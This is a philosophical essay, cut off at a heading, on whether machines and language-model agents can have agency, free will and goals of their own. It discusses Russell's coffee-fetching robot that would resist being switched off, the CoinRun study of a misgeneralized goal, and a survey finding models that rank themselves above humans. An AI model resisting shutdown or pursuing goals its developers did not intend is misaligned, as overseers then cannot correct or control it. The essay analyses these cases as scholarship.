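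Barandiaran and colleagues noted in 2009 that most models showed either how an individual might form or how a robot might steer, but seldom how one depends on the other. They thought robots could be given habits to maintain instead of a metabolism, an approach they regarded as almost unexplored. A person who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running, so she keeps running, but if she stops for a few months she may lose the habit. A robot might likewise have patterns of behaviour that last only as long as it keeps practising them. It could then succeed or fail at maintaining them even if its body was never at risk.

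Phones already protect themselves in a small way by slowing their processors when they get too hot. Otherwise, the heat could damage the circuits that do the regulating. Few people would say this makes a phone more of an agent than a chess computer, which does nothing to protect itself but can reach checkmate against almost any defence.

### Staying alive and having other goals

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, which feeds the flame. But it does not look for more wax when the candle burns low, and few people think it acts. Jaeger and Di Paolo would agree, because Jaeger requires a system that builds the structures that keep it going, and Di Paolo requires one that adapts. But if we require adapting, it seems to explain much of why the bacterium acts and the flame doesn't. The bacterium's need for food then explains why finding sugar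 is good for it.

Living agents have goals other than staying alive. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of something she cares about more. Jaeger acknowledges such cases, but he explains most sacrifices by their benefit to relatives or others of the same species, and says that humans need considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive. Even if he is right about where a hunger striker's capacity for commitment came from, her goal is not to stay alive, and refusing to eat is plainly something she does. Tomczyk gives milder examples, observing that watching a film or voting in an election does not directly serve the body's survival. Goals probably first came from the need to stay alive, but people have many that do not depend on it.

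Jaeger also predicted that, because algorithms cannot make their own hardware, they would rely on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. He thought it extremely unlikely that a general AI system with aims of its own would operate freely outside its computing environment. This does not follow, because even something that is barely an agent can do great damage without maintaining itself. A virus has no metabolism and cannot reproduce without a host cell, yet viruses have killed millions of people. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and probably wrecked about a thousand of them, while the plant's screens showed normal readings. People wrote the worm and built the equipment it controlled, but once it was inside, nobody had to pass on its commands.

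A machine might also protect itself without having any need to live. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot would have a reason to prevent that. An animal looks for food to stay alive, whereas this robot would try to stay on so that it could get the coffee. Jonas could still say that the robot's existence meant nothing to it, but people might still have trouble switching it off.

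## Does agency require a mind that acts for reasons?

If Russell's robot stops someone from switching it off, we would naturally say that it wants to fetch the coffee and believes it must stay on to do so. On the standard theory of action, the robot has acted only if it really has such a desire and belief and they caused its movement. A robot without a mind is therefore inert on this theory, even while it is physically restraining someone.

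### Davidson's climber

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the standard conception of action to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson thought these were several descriptions of a single action. The man meant to flip the switch, and alerting the burglar was the same event, so he did that too, though not intentionally. If a draught had slammed a door and alerted the burglar, that would not have been anyone's action.

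So a machine can do things by accident only if it also does something on purpose. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records while freeing disk space. If it freed the space intentionally, deleting the records was also its action. If it did nothing intentionally, the loss either just happened, like a disk failure, or was something the people running the program did.

According to a paper Davidson published in 1963, what makes an action intentional is how it comes about. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, sets out the theory as three conditions. A person does something intentionally if and only if, for some property F:

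- she is in favour of actions that have F;
- she believes that what she is doing has F;
- this belief and this desire cause her, in the right way, to do it.

A man wants to light a room, believes that flipping the switch will do it, and flips the switch because of that desire and belief.

Davidson used another example to show why the last condition includes the words "in the right way". An exhausted climber is holding a man on a rope. She wants to be rid of his weight and realises that she could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire caused her hand to open and would have given her a reason to open it, but, as Brewer explains, that is not enough for her to have acted for that reason.

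Something similar could happen in a machine. Suppose a program has the goal of freeing disk space and calculates that deleting an old log file would help. The calculation makes the disk overheat and fail, which destroys the file. The program's goal and its information about the file caused the loss, but the program did not delete the file. So anyone who thinks machines can act also has to explain the right way for goals and information to cause an action, and Davidson doubted that anyone could.

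On one view, an agent guides what she does while she is doing it. If the rope had snagged, a climber who meant to drop the man would have tried to free the rope, but the frightened climber's hand would just have opened. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that such guidance did not require beliefs and desires. He contrasted a spider walking across the ground, which guides its own movement, with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the walking spider's behaviour in a separate category between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

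Davidson was stricter, arguing that only creatures with a language can have beliefs. Oddly, this seems to put a talking machine closer to agency than a dog. But he also thought that a speaker's words get their meaning from a history of interacting with other people and with the things the words are about, so fluent text alone would not have persuaded him that a machine has beliefs.

### Agents without minds

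In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition of agency that does not mention beliefs or desires. They required an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. By their definitions, a system is interactive if it and its surroundings can affect each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A spam filter might qualify, because it sorts the messages it receives, updates itself at night when no mail is arriving, and sorts differently after users mark its mistakes.

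Floridi and Sanders accepted that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of detail at which we examine it. A learning program seems adaptable to someone watching its behavior, but someone reading its code may see only a program following fixed rules. They thought we should choose the level that suits our purpose. Abel and colleagues later made a similar point about frames of reference.

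Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied a similar idea to ChatGPT and other language models. In his view, they can complete tasks successfully without the intelligence that a person would need. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, does not agree that these systems lack intelligence, but she doubts that they are agents. She would reserve "agent" for things that something can be "up to". A spam filter determines which messages get through, but we might say that this is up to the filter only in the sense that whether a cricket match goes ahead is up to the weather.

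### A sponge larva and a Minecraft player

Another approach is to describe what kind of agent something is, and to what degree. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes an agency profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and to what extent it acts for reasons. A chess program would score highly on goal-directedness but has little direct effect on anything beyond the board. Davidson's requirement that an agent act for reasons is only one of the five dimensions, so a system that scores poorly on it might still have considerable agency.

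In a paper they updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton describe a similar profile of the seven capacities they used to judge the robot vacuum. They also apply it to a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to attach itself.

An AI agent is a useful comparison with the larva. *Voyager* (2023) describes a program that uses a language model to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. The program's overall goal is "discovering as many diverse things as possible", according to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). The model proposes a task, writes a short program to carry it out, receives feedback from the game, including any errors, and checks whether the task succeeded.

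Chai and Railton do not score Voyager and say only a little about the larva. The table's ratings are rough judgements based on how each system works.

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and its options | Low: it detects light and immediate threats | High within the game: it receives a description of its position, health, tools and surroundings |
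| Goal-directedness: having goals and using its resources to reach them | Moderate: it swims until it finds somewhere to settle | High: it keeps setting itself tasks that serve the overall goal |
| Expectation: estimating how good each option would be | None known | Moderate: it considers which tasks are possible with what it has |
| Decision-making: selecting and starting a course of action | Low: it responds to what it encounters | High: it chooses among many tasks and ways of doing them |
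| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | None | High: it writes out several steps and checks the result |
| Learning: revising its expectations when things turn out differently | Little or none known | Moderate: it saves programs that worked, but the language model itself does not change |
| Autonomy: using the other capacities without outside control | High | High once started, but only within the game |

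Both would count as agents under a lenient test, and perhaps neither would under a strict one, but either result would hide how different they are. The larva needs nobody's help but can do very little, whereas Voyager can do far more but only in a game that people run for it. The profile also suggests how each might fail. If a diver's lamp draws the larva to a bad part of the reef, the larva may attach itself there and never correct the mistake. If Voyager tries to make a tool without enough wood, it gets an error message and can go and find more.

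Chai and Railton also think that autonomy can improve learning. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better with less human input. Chai and Railton conclude that it is increasingly out of date to think a program can produce only what people put into it.

We shouldn't add up the scores, since the capacities differ in kind, and Chai and Railton reject a single ranking. A profile also doesn't show how much of each capacity a system needs to act at all. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can act could accept every entry in the table and still deny that Voyager acts.

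### Free will

Free will seems to require more than agency, but some philosophers argue that a machine could have it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions he considers necessary and sufficient. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it. It must also control its actions, in the sense that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

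Suppose a woman on a committee raises her hand to vote yes. Her intention made the difference if she would not have raised her hand without it, and would still have raised her hand with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. List thinks the intention is usually a better explanation than the exact state of her brain, because she could have had the same intention and raised her hand with a slightly different brain state.

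List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we can explain it best by assuming that it does. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but for List a good explanation is only evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not make her able to drive.

List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can have alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals, even though its exact state settles what it does next. Two copies of a travel program might have the same flight information and the same preferences but differ in the exact contents of their memory, so one books a morning flight and the other an afternoon flight. Given only what each copy "believes" and "wants", either choice is possible.

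But we can find alternatives in almost anything if we leave out enough detail. If we know only roughly how hard someone spun a roulette wheel, it could stop at any number, even if its exact speed determines which one. List can exclude the wheel because it does not evaluate the numbers and choose one, but then it is mostly his first condition, not the presence of alternatives, that separates agents from other systems.

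List also excludes a simple chess computer, because a rule that connects each position to a move describes it just as well. He admits in a footnote that stating the rule may require mentioning what the computer is trying to maximise. Nobody predicts a strong chess program's moves by working through its code, either. List says that a system could qualify if it were too complex for any other kind of explanation to be practical. If that is enough, a strong chess program would seem to have at least a little free will.

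List also discusses the objection that AI systems act only when prompted. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should understand such systems as partners in collaborations that people initiate and supervise. List replies that a system may have free will while it is making choices, even if it is on standby the rest of the time, and he compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal.

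Unlike List, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some current systems have free will. His abstract, in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, uses two cases, Voyager and an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain what they do is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and follow their intentions. He calls this functional free will, and says it does not imply that they are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of causes. He told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that we have to judge from the outside because we can never really observe anything from the inside.

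List, whose theory Martela uses, would call it "free will" rather than "functional free will", because he worries that "functional" makes it sound like a lesser version of something else.

Martela's argument is more convincing for some of Voyager's behaviour than for the rest. Ordinary code explains why it always gets a new task when it finishes one. Voyager's goal may better explain why it looks for iron after making a stone pickaxe, because mining iron in Minecraft requires at least a stone pickaxe. But this might show only that the model produces the plan a person with that goal would produce. Martela invented Spitenik, so it can illustrate the theory but can't provide independent evidence that machines have free will.

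### Does there have to be a subject?

Martela and List both think that something could act freely without being conscious, that is, without having any experiences. Others think that an action must belong to somebody, and that there is nobody to act if there is no experience.

One reason for this view is that the standard theory seems to leave out the agent. It explains an action as a movement caused by a desire and a belief. The climber let go of the rope because of a desire and a belief, but did not do so on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that any attempt to build action out of simpler parts will fail. Others, drawing on Kant, think we have to understand action from the agent's own perspective. If they are right and a machine has no perspective, we could describe everything that happens inside it without finding an action.

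Anscombe's work suggests another reason. She pointed out that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Someone stirring soup does not need to look at her hand to know that she is stirring. A computer can keep a log of its actions, but reading a log is more like watching a recording of oneself.

List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A being that had experiences but controlled nothing would not be acting, while an imagined "zombie" that behaves and works exactly like a person but experiences nothing could meet all three of his conditions. This example won't persuade an opponent, who can say that the zombie only seems to act.

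Companies are a better example because they exist. A company can buy a rival, break a contract and outlive its founders, but few people think it feels anything. Chai and Railton point out that the law can regulate companies without assuming that each has a single mind. An opponent can reply that a company acts only through its employees, who are conscious. Answering this would require a company with no people in it, whose agency would be as controversial as an AI agent's.

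Sleepwalking is also hard to interpret. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove more than 20 kilometres to his in-laws' home, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. He argued in his defence that he had been asleep, and the jury acquitted him. He must have steered and braked on the way, so his behaviour was somewhat flexible. People who think agency requires consciousness can say that this was not his action because he was not aware of it.

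But a sleepwalker also can't reconsider what he is doing or weigh it against the things he cares about, and List would say that this is why he doesn't have free will. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, because the sleepwalker loses awareness and these abilities together. An AI system might be able to reconsider and explain its plans without experiencing anything, and we can't judge that case from our intuitions about sleepwalkers.

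### Looking inside a language model

If having the right functions is enough, researchers can look for them. Critics say that language models only produce text that is statistically likely to follow their input, and point out that the models may contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question. List cites a reply by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world would help it to predict. They think that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

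Some evidence supports them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models had internal representations of where places are and when historical figures lived. But finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. For example, a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their bones, even though the person doesn't use that information to know their own age.

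Better evidence comes from changing an internal state and seeing what happens. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a Claude model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often internally represented a word for the end of the second line before it started that line. In one case the word was "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity representing "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

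This is close to List's test for control, because changing the state changed the result. It also helps with the climber's problem. The model adjusted the words before the new word so that the line made sense, as something guided by a plan would, rather than just outputting the new word. But a plan for one line of a poem is much less than a lasting desire. Stronger evidence would be an internal goal that persisted across many tasks and had the same effect however people worded their instructions.

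Researchers can also test whether a model knows what it meant to do. In another 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But when he also inserted the idea of bread into Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude often said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal states and not just on rereading the text, which is a little like the self-knowledge Anscombe described. But this ability was unreliable, and in a related test the best models noticed an inserted idea only about a fifth of the time.

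People also sometimes misreport their reasons. In a study from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. A model's mistaken explanation therefore does not prove that it had no reasons.

These experiments provide much less evidence about experience. Chai and Railton distinguish access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide one's actions, from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain. They think a system's model of itself could be the beginning of access consciousness, but they currently see little reason to think AI agents have experiences.

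Whether evidence from inside a model could change this depends on what produces consciousness. Giulio Tononi and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that free will requires consciousness, think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on what program it runs. On their theory, a language model running on ordinary computer chips would not have free will, whatever researchers found in its internal activity, but the same model might have it if it ran on very different hardware.

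## Can goals that people gave a machine be its own?

If researchers found a lasting goal inside a language model that guided what it did across many tasks, a sceptic could accept the finding and still say that the goal really belongs to the company that trained the model. A commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) argues that if we can speak of a self-driving car's intention to avoid an obstacle at all, we mean something that people designed it to do. Jaeger makes the more general claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside.

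Philosophers call a purpose derived if a thing has it only because of what somebody else wants, and original if the thing has it independently. A corkscrew's purpose is derived, because if everyone forgot about wine, nothing in the metal would make it a tool for opening bottles rather than an oddly shaped hook. The objection to saying that a machine's goals can be its own is that every machine's purpose is derived in the same way, however complicated the machine gets.

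### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett thought that purposes that start out as derived could become as real as anyone's. He began with a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is then shipped to Panama, where for some years such machines could not tell the quarter-balboa from a quarter. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, and accepting a quarter is a mistake in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett and his opponents agreed that, in this case, what counts as a mistake depends entirely on the machine's owners.

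He then asked the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century. The only way to get there is to hibernate until 2401 in a capsule that must be protected and kept powered. A fixed installation cannot move if someone builds a motorway through it, so the sleeper has a giant robot built around the capsule. The robot must find energy, notice danger and move out of the way. If other people have had the same idea, it may also have to compete with their robots for fuel, or form alliances with them. Since the sleeper is unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to put some other cause ahead of the sleeper's life.

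Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived purposes must say that this robot merely behaves as if it were planning. Dennett replied that people are in the same position, borrowing Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for genes. Human bodies exist because bodies like them carried genes into the next generation, much as the robot exists to carry its sleeper into the next era. But people use contraception and join monasteries, and we still regard a monk's devotion as his own rather than his genes'.

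Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this parallel as too radical, when nobody disputes the biology behind it. But they could accept the biology and still reject the parallel, because an engineer has a purpose to pass on to a robot, while genes and natural selection have none. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, describes this position before arguing against it, and quotes William James, who wrote that survival enters physiology only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future". If James was right, people's purposes are not derived, because there was nobody to derive them from.

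Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight, but he thought it could still favour hearts because they pump blood, and that real purposes grew out of this process. If so, it is hard to see why a designer's foresight should make a machine's purposes less real. If a factory built one robot and lightning somehow assembled an identical one from scrap, it would be odd if only the second could have goals of its own. An opponent may say that neither could, but that objection does not depend on people having given the factory robot its goals.

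### What makes a person's goals her own

People also get many of their goals from others, so philosophers have tried to say which of a person's goals are still her own. Kant thought that someone who acts on a desire, even a kind one, follows a law that nature has given her. She governs herself only when she acts on a principle because she sees that everyone could act on it, as when she keeps a promise she would benefit from breaking. Kant called this autonomy because her own reason makes the law.

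If a machine checked its principles in this way only because its programmers had told it to, it would be obeying the programmers, so it would not be autonomous in Kant's sense. But Kant thought that people would not be autonomous either if natural causes determined everything they did. In 1788 he compared such a person's freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. He avoided this conclusion by arguing that people, as they are in themselves, stand outside the chain of natural causes. Many later Kantians drop that claim. They require only that an agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act, and this requirement does not rule out machines.

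Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that a desire that moves a person is her own if she wants to be moved by it. He imagined an addict who hates his craving and another who is glad of his. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own. Frankfurt thought it made no difference where the desires came from. He later accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she did because of it.

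On this view, a designed machine could own its goals by endorsing them. A chess program has no attitude towards its aim of winning, so it does not own that aim. A language model can write that it is glad to be helpful, but training produced both that sentence and the helpfulness. The attitude would count as endorsement in Frankfurt's sense only if it affected which aim the model acted on when its aims conflicted.

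Critics think endorsement is too easy to manufacture. Alfred Mele described two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works long hours because of values she has developed over many years. Beth cares more about other things, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. The next morning she endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele thinks Beth does not hold them autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values.

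On this history-based view, a system that engineers designed could still have goals of its own. A neural network has no values before its training, and no ability to assess them, so the first round of training has nothing to bypass. The same is true of a newborn baby. Beth's case is closer to a company retraining a finished system that already had stable aims and could reflect on them.

Mele tested how much a designer matters with another case, the zygote argument. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with him once the zygote exists. He grows up, reflects on his values and does what Diana planned because he has carefully decided it is best.

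Many people feel that Ernie is not free. But if the same zygote had formed naturally in the same place, he would have had the same life and the same thoughts. Anyone who thinks Ernie is unfree must say the same about everyone in a deterministic world, or explain why Diana's intention makes a difference. Mele does not commit himself to either answer. The case is useful for thinking about machines because Diana controls far more than any engineer does. If Ernie's goals can still be his own, the fact that a designer had a purpose in mind is not enough to show that a machine's goals aren't its own.

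Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press buttons that affect his brain as he reasons. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so as a child. In the fourth, ordinary causes in a deterministic world had the same effect. In every case Plum thinks the murder through and endorses his reasons. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible even in the fourth. Michael McKenna, by contrast, argues that if Plum can be responsible in the fourth case, he can also be responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him.

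Pereboom's question is about blame, but for goals the case with the buttons does seem to differ from the others. If the neuroscientists stopped pressing the buttons, Plum's selfishness would presumably fade. If he had instead been programmed or raised to be selfish, he would remain so long after the people responsible had died. Goals in machines differ in a similar way. A destination that a passenger enters in a self-driving taxi lasts for one trip, while an aim that a system acquired in training persists whoever is using it, and may conflict with what the user wants.

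### Dretske and Butlin on learning

Dretske also thought that history matters, but he grouped evolution with design and set learning apart from both. In a 1999 paper he discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose red flowers turn white in midsummer, when hummingbirds leave and moths that see white better at night remain. Botanists say that the plant changes colour to attract pollinators. According to Bauer, Dretske objected that it would change colour whether or not this attracted any. The plant has the genes to do so because earlier plants that changed colour left more offspring, but nothing in its own life connected the season with the colour.

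Dretske contrasted a plant that changes colour with a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The bird then avoids anything that looks like a monarch, including the viceroy, which he took to be harmless. The structuring cause of its avoidance is its own experience, not an engineer's wiring or its ancestors' success. He concluded that, unlike the plant, the bird acts for a reason of its own.

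Dennett replied with the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning a purpose. Dretske accepted that such behaviour has no reasons behind it. Another critic, Jerry Fodor, asked when the learning is supposed to end and the real thing begin, and whether anything marks the change.

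Dretske's view is surprisingly favourable to machines. When Dennett asked him about the hibernation robot, he answered that engineers could build something that acquired original meanings and purposes, but that it would first have to spend some time learning from its surroundings.

Butlin, who pointed out that the picture-sorting network AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions without pursuing anything, adds a requirement. The system must learn to do things because of what they make possible later. AlexNet cannot, since the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system makes a series of moves, each of which affects the situation it faces next, and it learns from a numerical reward. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. For each situation s and move a, it keeps an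 estimate, Q(s, a), of how many points will follow. After each move it shifts the estimate in the direction of:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the points it has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best move there. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later points count for less.

Suppose a switch opens a door to a treasure worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program moves each estimate halfway towards its new value. The first time the program takes the treasure, the formula gives 10, so the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it presses the switch, it scores no points, but the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for pressing the switch rises to 2.25. The program learns to press the switch because doing so leads to the treasure, although nobody wrote a rule about switches.

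Butlin thinks that this sort of history gives the whole system a goal, and that systems become agents gradually as they learn. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, he thinks they remain agents after training stops. He also accepts the awkward consequence that a network trained simply to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played just as well, because its learning never depended on what the moves achieved.

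By the same test, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word is not an agent, since its predictions during training never change what it reads next. But companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, such as repairing a program, in which each command affects what the model sees afterwards. Models trained this way seem to meet Butlin's condition. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

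Evolution made the bird find vomiting unpleasant, and the bird then learned what to avoid. If inheriting that standard doesn't prevent the bird's avoidance from being its own, it is not clear why a reward chosen by engineers should prevent a machine's goals from being its own.

### How training produces a goal that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of many simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Large language models have billions of weights. Together these determine what the model does, but they contain no line of code specifying what goals it should have.

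Engineers start with random weights, so at first the model produces nonsense. They then show it a piece of text with the next word hidden, and it gives every possible word a probability. If it gives the right word a probability p, its error is −log p, which is large when p is small. A program works out how much the error L would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and adjusts all of them by the rule:

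new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that the engineers choose. If raising a weight would increase the error at a rate of 2, and η is 0.01, the program lowers the weight by 0.02. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely.

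Training strengthens whatever in the network contributed to a good score, which could be a fact, a habit or an aim. The engineers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring rule, but not the weights. The score determines which changes training keeps, but it doesn't enter the network as a goal. If several aims would earn the same score on every training task, nothing in the score favours the one the engineers intended.

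Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues gave a clear example in a paper first released in 2021. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. A program generated the levels, so the network could not memorise one route, but the coin was always at the far right. The network earned a reward only for reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin. The network still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it often went past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

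During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, and the network had learned to reach the end. When the researchers varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels, the mistake became much less common.

Samuel had written that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, apart from the occasional malfunction. Here the programmers wanted the coin, and nothing malfunctioned, since the code ran as written. The programmers did cause the result by always putting the coin in the same place, as Samuel could reply, but causing a goal is different from having it. A father who always hides Easter eggs in the garden may teach his daughter to search gardens, though he never had the goal of searching them himself.

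The network didn't necessarily own the goal of running right in any rich sense just because nobody else had that goal. Frankfurt would say it didn't, because it had no attitude toward running right. It may not even have had a goal, only a habit of moving in one direction while avoiding danger. On Butlin's account, though, the network was an agent, and it pursued something not quite the same as what its makers wanted.

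### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Language models learn from much more varied material than CoinRun, so it is harder to tell what aims they end up with, if any. To investigate this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the outcomes, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

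They then looked for a single scale that could explain the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

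Larger models had more definite preferences, which fitted such a scale better. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. No developer would have asked for some of the rankings, such as those in which a model valued itself above humans. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

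That conclusion may be premature. A novelist could answer all 500 questions consistently as one of her characters without sharing that character's preferences, and a model trained on a great deal of text about what people and fictional robots want could do the same. The study also relied mainly on stated preferences, where choosing an outcome had no consequences.

Several studies suggest that the preferences a model expresses depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that models' apparent consistency varied with the method of questioning, and two 2025 studies that found large gaps between models' stated values and their choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently in different deployment settings. A preference that changes with the setting is hard to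 call the model's own, though people also express different preferences at work and at home.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single scale could reproduce six models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. But they had asked the models to estimate what a particular person would pay, so the result doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

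Other results are more favourable to Mazeika and colleagues. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely made circular choices in economic problems, and that their attitudes to risk varied nearly fourfold between model families. It also warns that being coherent about money is different from ignoring economically irrelevant details.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models from ten providers to perform the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. The models had broadly similar preferences, and all twenty tended to avoid questions about uncomfortable truths. They may share these preferences because their training was similar, but that wouldn't show that the preferences aren't their own, since people who grow up in the same town also tend to like the same food.

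A preference should also affect how hard something works, at least sometimes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers measured which outcomes each model ranked highly, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told a model that success would bring about an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which kind of outcome the model had been told about found no reliable difference in quality, although other cues in the prompt did change how well the models wrote.

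One explanation is that the rankings are only a pattern in how models answer questions about rankings. But a model may also have treated the promised outcome as fiction, which would be reasonable, since its essay was not really going to bring that outcome about. Or it may already have been doing its best, whether or not it liked the outcome. To separate these explanations, researchers would need outcomes that the model had good reason to believe in and tasks on which it was not already trying as hard as it could.

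## What starts a language-model agent, and what keeps it going?

A language model's preferences, if it has any, have no effect until another program calls it, which means sending it some text and asking for a continuation. The model is a large file of weights, and the call doesn't change them. A language model therefore seems to fit the description "inert until something starts it" better than most machines do, because something has to start it again for every reply.

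Yet an AI agent built on such a model can work for hours on a single instruction, because the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, calls the model repeatedly.

### One call

A model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. As in training, it gives every possible token a probability of coming next (GPT-3 had about 50,000 to choose from). The software then picks one of the likelier tokens at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. It adds that token to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a token that means "stop" or reaches a limit.

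*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) points out that none of these steps stores anything in the model. Only the text has to carry over from one token to the next. Servers usually save some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but they can discard these and recalculate them from the text. If you ask a simple chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret, it has nowhere to keep one. Unless it writes the number down, it picks one only when you ask what the number was. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans.

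Conversations work the same way. Anthropic tells developers that its service is "stateless", so a program that continues a conversation with Claude normally sends the whole conversation each time. The developer can write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its servers so the program doesn't have to send it again, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

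### From an instruction to a finished task

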